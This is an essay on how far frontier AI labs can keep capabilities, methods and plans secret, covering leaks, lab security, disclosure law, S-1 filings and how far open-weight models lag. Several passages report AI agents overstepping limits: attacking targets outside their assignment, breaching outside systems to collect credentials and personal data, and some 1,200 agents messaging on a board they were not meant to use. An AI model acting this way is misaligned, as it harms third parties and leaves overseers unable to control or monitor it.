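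Public resignations have mostly revealed what people inside a lab think, and very little about its technology. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, has said he is 90 percent certain that spies have already infiltrated the big labs, according to NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley*. This is worth taking seriously as an insider's opinion, but it doesn't identify any spies.

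Such opinions can also spread from one insider to another. In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and he showed it to board members after a hacker took details of GPT-4 from the company's Slack. A lab researcher later told Harris and Harris a joke that was nearly the same as the title. The joke may be independent evidence of what staff believed, or it may have started with the memo.

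The law protects some disclosures. Federal law lets employees reveal a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official in order to report a suspected crime. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess major safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include journalists, so an employee who gave a memo to a newspaper, as OpenBrain's whistleblower does in *AI 2027*, would take a much greater legal risk than one who sent it to the attorney general.

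These protections mean that a lab can't legally keep every secret from the government, even if it keeps them all from competitors. They may also reduce leaks to the press, because people who can report a danger elsewhere have less reason to call a reporter.

### How labs try to keep knowledge in

Companies can sometimes keep valuable ideas secret for years. Aschenbrenner says quantitative trading firms such as Jane Street do this, though his evidence is secondhand. These firms also have some advantages over AI labs in keeping secrets. They don't sell their strategies to the public or need to impress other scientists. In New York, where many of them are based, employers can also pay departing staff to stay out of the industry until what they know is less useful.

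Even so, Jane Street has had the same trouble as the labs. In 2024 it sued two traders who had left for a competitor, Millennium, and accused them of taking a strategy with them. Suing over a secret can expose part of it, as happened here when a court hearing revealed that the strategy involved options in India, which Jane Street had wanted to keep secret. The firms settled later that year.

OpenAI had begun adding internal barriers by 2025. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes "information tenting", in which employees can discuss a project only after the company has formally admitted them to it. OpenAI had used this kind of isolation for o1, which it developed under the codename Strawberry. The rules frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Wilkins reports that OpenAI also installed fingerprint scanners and blocked its computers from connecting to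 the internet without approval.

This resembles the compartments that RAND recommends at SL3. But the five insiders said that anyone with access to the main code repository could read about projects they didn't work on. If so, parts of OpenAI fell short of the need-to-know sharing that RAND recommends at SL2. OpenAI has been working on this, and in August 2026 an executive reportedly moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

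By November 2026, AI labs were hiring people who had worked in government counterintelligence. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and divided its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". OpenAI's head of corporate security spent almost 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic had hired from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs, which involve monitoring its own staff. At Meta, other employees can't enter the superintelligence lab's building, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

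Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities. It also warned that governments and competitors might pressure employees. Vetting applicants wouldn't catch someone whose loyalties change after they're hired, which is one reason to monitor staff as well.

It is too early to know whether these measures work. Several are less than two years old, and a good measure would produce few visible results. A list of known leaks can make labs look worse at keeping secrets than they are, because outsiders can't count the methods that never leaked, or better, because nobody can count the thefts that went unnoticed.

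### How many people can keep a secret?

The labs try to limit who knows what because a secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a probability *p* of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that none of *N* people leaks it that year is (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 0.1 percent, this is 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent, for 3,000 people, 74 percent for 300, and 97 percent for 30.

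The risk also grows over time. A group of 300 has a 41 percent chance of going three years without a leak, while a group of 30 has a 91 percent chance. The 250 people in OpenBrain's first silo in *AI 2027* would have a 78 percent chance of going a year without a leak, but that figure leaves out the spies China already has among them in the scenario.

The 0.1 percent rate is only an illustration, but it isn't absurd for a lab. If 10 percent of insiders leave each year and 1 percent of them tell a new employer the secret, departures alone produce that rate.

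Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used real cases to estimate how often insiders leak secrets. He wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon be exposed. He used three secrets that insiders had revealed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the Tuskegee study that left Black men's syphilis untreated, and unreliable forensic work at the FBI. For each, he assumed that the probability of exposure had reached at least half by the time the secret came out, and worked backward to a leak rate per person. The results range from about 4 in a million per year for PRISM to about 250 in a million for the FBI.

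The table uses the simple formula to show the chance of a year without a leak at each rate.

| People who know | 0.1% a year (illustration) | 0.0245% a year (Grimes, highest) | 0.0004% a year (Grimes, lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5% | 48% | 98.8% |
| 300 | 74% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 30 | 97% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

At Grimes's lowest rate, even a secret shared by 3,000 people would usually last for years. But Grimes got that rate by assuming that the NSA's entire staff of about 30,000 knew about PRISM, a very generous assumption he chose to favor the conspirators. If only 300 had known, the same method would give a rate 100 times higher, about 0.04 percent a year.

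Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, criticizes these guesses and points out that Grimes has no data on secrets that people successfully kept. Grimes acknowledges that using only exposed cases might make his rates too high, but he thinks his other assumptions more than make up for it. Robbins also found that in Grimes's graph, the chance that a secret has already come out starts to fall as conspirators die, which is impossible. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, adds up the risk over time, which avoids this problem.

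Grimes's model also behaves oddly for large groups, because he uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks per year. A chance can't be more than 1, so the expected number of leaks can't be more than one a year, however many people are involved, and no group can reach a 95 percent chance of exposure in less than about three years. With 3,000 people, each with a 0.1 percent chance of leaking in a year, his formula gives a 39 percent chance of a year without a leak, while the simple formula gives 5 percent. For small groups the two formulas nearly agree.

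Under the model, a secret project also has its best chance when the group is small. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, calculates that at Grimes's lowest leak rate, 100 conspirators would have about a 4 percent chance of exposure in 100 years. He adds that insiders often have strong reasons to stay silent, since they could lose money and their reputation or go to prison. Lab employees who own valuable shares have similar reasons, though a better offer from a competitor could weaken them.

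The least realistic assumption in both formulas is that people leak independently. Colleagues often react to the same events, so a scandal may lead several of them to talk in the same month. Researchers who leave together, as Dean and his colleagues did, also take their knowledge out at the same time. Suppose that nobody would leak in half of all years, and that each person has a 0.2 percent chance of leaking in the other half. The average is still 0.1 percent a year. A group of 3,000 would almost certainly have a leak in a bad year, but its overall chance of getting through a given year without one rises from 5 percent to about 50 percent.

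Spies make independence even less realistic, because they look for the insider who is easiest to bribe or threaten. A small group with one vulnerable member may be less secure than a larger group without one. Counting the people who know a secret also doesn't account for break-ins like Hacktron's, in which a few stolen accounts gave access to the work of people who had leaked nothing.

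## What labs publish, file and are made to disclose

Labs also deliberately release a lot of information. They publish some of it to attract customers and researchers, and investors or regulators require the rest. The content depends mostly on the audience. Customers want to know what a model can do, investors want to know what it costs, and regulators want to know whether it is dangerous, but none of them needs instructions for building it.

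### Papers and system cards

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion weights), its architecture, the mix of training data and the computing power used for training. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave none of these. OpenAI said it withheld them, along with the training method, because of competition and the safety implications of large models. The leading American labs now normally omit such details about their flagship models.

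*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The drop overstates how much the companies changed, because the researchers also changed their questions. Still, it supports Aschenbrenner's observation that leading labs no longer publish their most valuable methods.

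Labs usually release a model with a system card, a report on how the model behaved in tests. Some of these tests check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. System cards can be frank about capabilities. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A competitor reading this learns that such a model is possible but gets little help in building one. The public has to trust the lab, which chooses most of the tests and interprets the results.

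### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can check some of these claims. Two of the best known are METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete on their own, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra attacked simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI reported the result on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling out the model to customers.

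Evaluators need the lab's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and labs attach conditions. METR wrote in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. OpenAI had a reason to check the report because it had given METR sensitive information, but the arrangement also gave the company a say over what an independent evaluator told the public.

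Evaluators sometimes learn things that nobody could learn by using the product. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they weren't supposed to have. In September Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on Anthropic's share prospectus, that the company will keep its promise but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. How much the public gains from embedded evaluators will depend on what the labs let them publish.

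### What a company must tell investors

A private company can raise billions of dollars without telling the public much. In the United States, it can sell shares to institutions and wealthy people and file only a short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. The investors see detailed accounts, usually in confidence.

OpenAI is still in this position. The public knows some of its results from the press. Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027* (2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI's audited accounts showed a net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025, on revenue of about $13 billion.

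A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement, which for most American companies is Form S-1. It describes the business and its risks, names the people who control the company, and includes audited accounts and the company's most important contracts. Buyers can sue over a seriously false or misleading statement, so an S-1 is better evidence than a company's blog.

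The company can first send drafts to the SEC confidentially. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), it must then publish the S-1 and every earlier draft at least 15 days before its road show, when it pitches the offering to investors. Anthropic (2026) announced its first confidential draft on June 1, in a notice that gave neither the number of shares nor their price. It filed publicly almost five months later, on October 26. It set a price range 15 days after that, on November 10, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

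The rules also let a company withhold trade secrets. Under the SEC's regulations (2023 edition), a company generally doesn't have to file contracts that are ordinary for its kind of business, but it must file any on which the business substantially depends, such as a contract to buy most of the goods or services it needs. This probably covers a frontier lab's largest computing contracts. But the company may black out terms that it keeps private and that aren't material, meaning important to investors.

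Companies decide for themselves what to redact from their SEC filings. Until April 2019, they had to justify each set of redactions to the SEC in a formal request, according to *Guide to Maintaining the Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information* (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2024). Now they mark the redactions with brackets, and SEC staff may later ask for the full text and demand fewer redactions. The public can see the staff's first request and the letter that closes the review, but not the exchange in between.

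Either party to a contract may have to file it. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that a competitor's S-1 revealed Anthropic's largest known contract before Anthropic had filed anything publicly. Breheny and colleagues advise companies to coordinate redactions with their partners, because if a redacted term becomes public, the company may have to refile the contract with that term included.

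A lab can keep a training method secret more easily than a contract. Form S-1 doesn't require a company to explain its technology in enough detail for someone to copy it, so a lab can leave its methods out.

### What Anthropic's filing revealed

Anthropic's prospectus is 335 pages long, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) called it the clearest view yet of how companies pay for frontier AI. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. The Tech Portal reports from an amended filing of November 2 that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter alone, but made an operating loss of $567 million.

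The filing also lets outsiders estimate how much Anthropic spends on research. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $0.64 billion for free use of Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or about two-thirds, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models.

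Anthropic doesn't break this remainder down, and it treats its computing power as one shared resource, so a reader can't tell whether the money went into one huge training run, thousands of small experiments, or copies of Claude doing research. A breakdown would be one of the most useful things the filing could include for someone trying to detect an intelligence explosion inside a lab.

The computing contracts are much more detailed. Reuters saw a confidential draft about four weeks before the public filing. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) carried Reuters's figures, which show how much the commitments grew between the draft and the filing.

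| Partner | What Anthropic gets | Draft reported in September | Public filing in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Leased TPUs (Google's AI chips) | $161.2 billion | $161.2 billion |
| Google | TPUs | At least $111.1 billion | At least $114.5 billion |
| Amazon | Cloud computing, partly on Amazon's own chips | At least $110 billion | At least $110 billion |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Nvidia chips | Up to $84.5 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
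| Microsoft | Nvidia chips | At least $31.4 billion | At least $44.9 billion |
| AMD | AMD chips | More than $20 billion | More than $20 billion |

The public filing also described contracts of up to $44.6 billion with Nscale and about $41.3 billion with Lambda, two smaller cloud companies. Tom's Hardware added up all the deals named in the filing, including one for more TPUs, and got $782 billion to $807 billion.

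Even so, investors could not at first see the size of Anthropic's contractual obligations. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes that the table listing them was blank in the first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the October filing. Anthropic filled it in on November 2, reporting a total of $895.4 billion, plus another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under deals with no fixed amount.

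The named deals with stated amounts, excluding AMD and the additional TPUs, come to about $637 billion, roughly $258 billion less than Anthropic's own total. Some of the difference may be interest on the leases, data center rent or newer deals, but readers can't trace it. They can know a company's total spending without knowing what all of it will buy. Anthropic also doesn't say what share of its computing power comes from each type of chip, or how many gigawatts each type uses.

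Investors also learned about Anthropic's security. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced new model by more than a month to better protect its technology from theft. Competitors and spies could learn from this that the model was coming and that Anthropic hadn't been satisfied with its defenses. Anthropic had a commercial reason to disclose the delay, because a company should warn investors if such delays might happen again.

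The prospectus also describes Anthropic's business plan. As thezvi reads it, the core is "closing the loop", or having AI improve itself, and Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain kept the same strategy from the public. But thezvi complains that Anthropic barely mentions existential risk and tries to sound like a normal company. A prospectus has to be accurate, but it is written to sell shares, which affects what it emphasizes.

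Some of Anthropic's competitors already knew more about its business than the public did. Amazon and Google, which both develop rival models, handled 47 percent of its 2025 sales through their cloud services, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), and they can see some of its prices and commercial terms. Anthropic also rents their computers, so it can't keep its business very secret from them, whatever it files.

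Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). As a listed company, Anthropic must now keep publishing its financial results.

OpenAI also submitted a confidential draft, which it confirmed in June. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT owner OpenAI may delay IPO until 2027 on tech stock volatility* (2026) quotes it as explaining that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". In September, it ruled out listing in 2026, and The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) linked the decision to safety. By December, it expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was meanwhile seeking up to $20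 billion from private investors, and it still had no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which protects lab employees who report catastrophic dangers, also places duties on the labs. The strictest apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

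The same companies tell California's government more than they tell the public. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can't get these reports through records requests, but will get an anonymized annual summary starting in 2027.

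Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies copy Agent-2 and nobody gets hurt, so that part of the law would not require the lab to report the theft.

Securities law could fill this gap for Anthropic now that it is listed. A rule the SEC adopted in 2023 requires listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The attorney general can delay the disclosure to protect national security or public safety, and the theft of a frontier model seems a likely reason for a delay.

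The EU AI Act gives regulators more access to labs' methods. Since August 2025, companies that put general-purpose models on the European market have had to publish a summary of their training content. They must also document the training process, data and computing power, and give these records to the EU's AI Office on request. Those with the most powerful models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. But the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, so a regulator could learn how a lab trained a model without the public finding out.

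New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is similar to SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline for reporting a safety incident, 72 hours. Faster reports will help officials respond, but the public won't learn of incidents any sooner unless officials or companies publish the reports.

### How long incidents stayed hidden

In 2026 the delay between an incident and public knowledge of it ranged from a few days to about four months.

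| Incident | Time before the public knew |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 3 to 5 days (July 11–13 to July 16) |
| Anthropic models breach outside organizations during tests | Up to about 3 months (from April to July 30) |
| An AI agent gets into a Medicare portal | About 3 months |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | About 4 months |

The Hugging Face attack became public fastest because Hugging Face noticed it and had its own reasons to announce it, which it did on July 16. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. No duty to report could therefore have made OpenAI disclose its role before then.

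The longer delays may also include time before anyone at the lab had noticed anything, so they may reflect ignorance as well as secrecy. In Anthropic's case, an outside company's testing environment had allowed internet access against instructions. The Indian Express, citing the prospectus, reports that four models then got into real systems during exercises that lasted 10 to 34 hours. One of them gained administrator access, collected credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic says its investigation found no evidence that the models deliberately evaded oversight.

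A lot could happen in several months in a scenario like *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain goes from Agent-2 to Agent-3 in two months. But a lab that wants to hide an attack on someone else's computers also needs the victim to stay quiet. An incident entirely inside the lab has no outside victim to report it, so you can't tell from a list of known incidents how many of those there were.

### Models that only the lab can use

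Most of these duties begin when a lab makes a model available to outsiders. SB 53 defines deployment this way, so a model used only inside the lab doesn't trigger the public report. OpenBrain's fictional agreement with Britain has a similar loophole. California partly closes the one in its own law by requiring the confidential summaries of risks from internal use.

Labs have told the public about some unreleased models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published a system card for it, but gave access only to selected organizations. METR had tested an early version in March, so the model had existed for at least a few weeks before the announcement. On May 8 METR added its result to a public chart, estimating that the model could do tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours.

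OpenAI advertised an unreleased model through its results. In September, it claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and in October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same model. Many included proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. Mathematicians could judge some of the model's work without access to it, but they couldn't see how often it had failed, how much computing power it had used, or what it could do outside mathematics.

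These cases are quite unlike Agent-2, whose full abilities only 250 people know. Anthropic and OpenAI both gained prestige, and perhaps investors, by showing their models. But these are models whose existence a lab chose to reveal, so they can't show that labs reveal every model they build. A lab also has less reason to boast about a model that is mainly good at AI research, because that would tell competitors how far ahead it is.

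Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Outsiders can't check them against the company's computing bill, because its prospectus combines the cost of internal use with the cost of training and research.

### Which secrets come out

A lab's publications, filings and required disclosures reveal more about its capabilities than about anything else except its existence, which is already public. This is because customers, evaluators and regulators all ask about capabilities. The information can still arrive months late, and the lab often chooses which abilities to demonstrate.

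Labs' plans become public mainly through disclosures to investors. Anthropic's contract with Amazon, for example, runs to 2036, and the amount Anthropic has promised to spend is public. Neither detail shows what Anthropic will train next or what it would do with a superintelligence.

Labs mostly keep their methods hidden from the public. Evaluators and EU officials may learn something about these methods but must keep it confidential. None of these channels releases the weights of a closed model, although a remark about delayed training can reveal that the lab was worried about protecting them.

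A secret national project that shut all these channels would therefore mainly hide capabilities and plans. It would do much less to protect its methods, since labs already leave these out of what they publish and lose them in other ways, such as through departing staff and break-ins. The secrecy would most affect customers, investors and voters, who now rely on these channels to learn what the labs are doing.

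## How long a hidden lead lasts against open-weight rivals

Even a lab that lost no files and no staff would eventually lose its lead, because rivals can reach the same results by themselves. Secrecy is more valuable the longer this takes. Open-weight models offer the best public evidence of how long it takes, since outsiders can compare them with what the leading labs were selling a few months earlier.

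### Catching up without spies

AI labs start from the same published research, buy similar chips and run into the same problems, so they often find the same solutions. Similarly, physicists in four countries independently came up with the idea of a nuclear reactor.

A rival catches up faster once it knows that something can be done. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but it didn't publish the details of its method and showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons in a similar way. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that R1 was 130 days behind the first closed model at its level. DeepSeek also published its training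 method, so later developers didn't have to rediscover it.

Rivals pick up smaller hints from a model's price and speed, which suggest how big it is, and from system cards and former employees. They can also use distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer doesn't get the weights or the training method, but it gains some of the stronger model's abilities without paying for the failed experiments behind them.

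Less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarizes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, explains that AI companies treat distillation as a breach of their terms of service because it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights. Several leading Chinese labs deny that they owe their progress to distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026).

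Rivals need access to a model to distill it, so a lab can prevent distillation by keeping the model for its own use. Its rivals also may not learn that they are behind. A hidden lead should therefore last somewhat longer than a public one, although rivals can still make the same discovery independently. Outsiders can measure only public leads.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson used the index to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. For each day from January 1 to May 28, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent day on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. On average, that day was four months earlier.

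The scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as having plausibly caught up if it beat an older leader in at least 5 percent of these runs. This standard is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when they required the open model's central score to be higher. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, so by central scores Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

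Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points on the index for January 2023 to October 2025. In early 2026 the gap was 8 points (90 percent confidence interval: 7 to 11), so the increase could be noise. Edwards and Emberson think both estimates may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and the index leaves out models that labs never release widely enough for public testing.

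For hacking, the lag has generally been longer. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), open models were 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

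AISI also warned that open models might not match the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April, and by October they still hadn't. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, score Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index, below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. They put the lag at six to seven months, though some scores come from only a few tests.

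Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models when the British and American governments tested how well it could write exploits. A headline in The Decoder suggests distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, as a possible reason. That would make sense if the public versions of American models refuse advanced hacking requests, because a rival would then have no answers to those requests to train on.

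The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, found longer lags on broader sets of tests. In April 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the same model matched one released only five months before it.

The measured gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on the test. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 98.7 percent on a public set of advanced high-school math problems. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and GPT-5.5 78 percent. The math problems were too easy to separate the two models, but easy tests can't fully explain open models' results in programming. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, while CAISI measured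 it as significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

Later estimates still range from about three to nine months. Mozilla, which advocates open models, fitted a curve to METR's measurements of task length and got 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (September 2026). By Raschka's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag had grown to 93 days by December 3, because it increases by a day each day until a better open model appears, and none had.

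The nine-month figure is Tom's Hardware's forecast of what could happen as American labs block distillation and Chinese labs lose access to rented chips. In November, the best closed model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Mozilla had found a gap of three points in September, but Artificial Analysis had since changed its tests, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. Raschka avoids that problem by using a version of the index meant for comparisons over time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to compare models from different years using any single set of tests, since each test reflects what mattered when its creators wrote it.

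| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
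| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

### What a few months are worth in computing power

If better methods make training *g* times more efficient each year, a lead of *t* months is equivalent to having *g*^(*t*/12) times as much computing power.

Aschenbrenner assumes half an order of magnitude a year, so *g* is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. A four-month lead is then worth about 1.5 times the computing power, which a rival could match with 50 percent more chips. The 10- to 100-fold advantage he hoped for would require a lead of two to four years.

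Epoch's central estimate of progress in methods is faster, about sixfold a year. At that rate, four months of progress amounts to a factor of 1.8, and a lab would still need about 15 months to get a tenfold advantage. The estimate is very uncertain, but even if methods improved twentyfold a year, four months of progress would amount to a factor of only 2.7.

| Lead in methods | Worth at Aschenbrenner's rate | Worth at sixfold a year |
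|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times the computing power | 1.6 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 year | 3.2 times | 6 times |
| 2 years | 10 times | 36 times |
| 4 years | 100 times | About 1,300 times |

These figures assume that a lab whose models are four months ahead also has methods four months ahead, but it may just have more chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25 operations, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24, about one-eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months later and scored 148 on the index, just below GPT-5's 150.

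Six months of ordinary progress would explain only about a factor of two. If the estimates are roughly right, Moonshot made up the rest in some other way. It may have had better methods than OpenAI, distilled other models, or tuned Kimi to the tests. OpenAI may also have spent some of its computing power on abilities the index doesn't measure. Depending on which of these is true, the American lead in methods could be longer than the lag suggests, or there could be no lead.

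### Models that outsiders can't compare

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can use. If the leading lab finishes a model *x* months before releasing it, and the open-weight developer holds its own finished model for *y* months, the lag between the finished models is the measured lag plus *x* minus *y*. With a measured lag of four months, a leader that waits six months and a follower that waits one month are nine months apart. At Aschenbrenner's rate, a nine-month lead is equivalent to having about 2.4 times the computing power.

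RedMonk found that open-weight developers generally wait longer than they used to between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and that their reasons have become more commercial, according to @IT. Some companies keep their best weights private. Alibaba, for example, offers its larger Qwen 4 model only as a service. If more Chinese companies did this, the open-weight lag would grow even if the companies themselves were no further behind.

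A lab's closest rival is usually another closed lab. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Six weeks later, Google publicly released Gemini 4 Argon, which according to Mantell and Stewart had the same score of 166 on Epoch's index. A company that hid a discovery would probably lose its lead to another American lab before an open-weight model caught up.

### Does a short lag mean that secrecy fails?

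One explanation for the short lag is that secrecy does little to slow rivals. Leading labs have published much less about their methods since 2023, yet Epoch's estimate of the lag has only grown from three months to four. The best proprietary models and open ones have not diverged much further in general ability so far, although Situational Awareness predicted "far more divergence ahead" in 2024.

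The other explanation is that the labs protect their secrets poorly. Aschenbrenner made an exception in case labs "instantly leak the algorithmic secrets", and he could say that this happened. This makes his prediction hard to refute, since he can count a widening gap as a success and blame leaks for a narrow one.

A better test is to compare rivals with different opportunities to steal. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, by Raschka's count. Meta had plenty of chips and could hire from its competitors, so it had little need for espionage. The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release, almost four months more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Distillation or espionage might explain why the Chinese model did better, but its developer, Moonshot, may just be better at training models, and we can't tell which from one pair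 of companies.

Anthropic described new protections against distillation in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If the lag now grows, that would suggest that rivals had relied on copying. But a shortage of chips could also make it grow. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it can't get enough chips.

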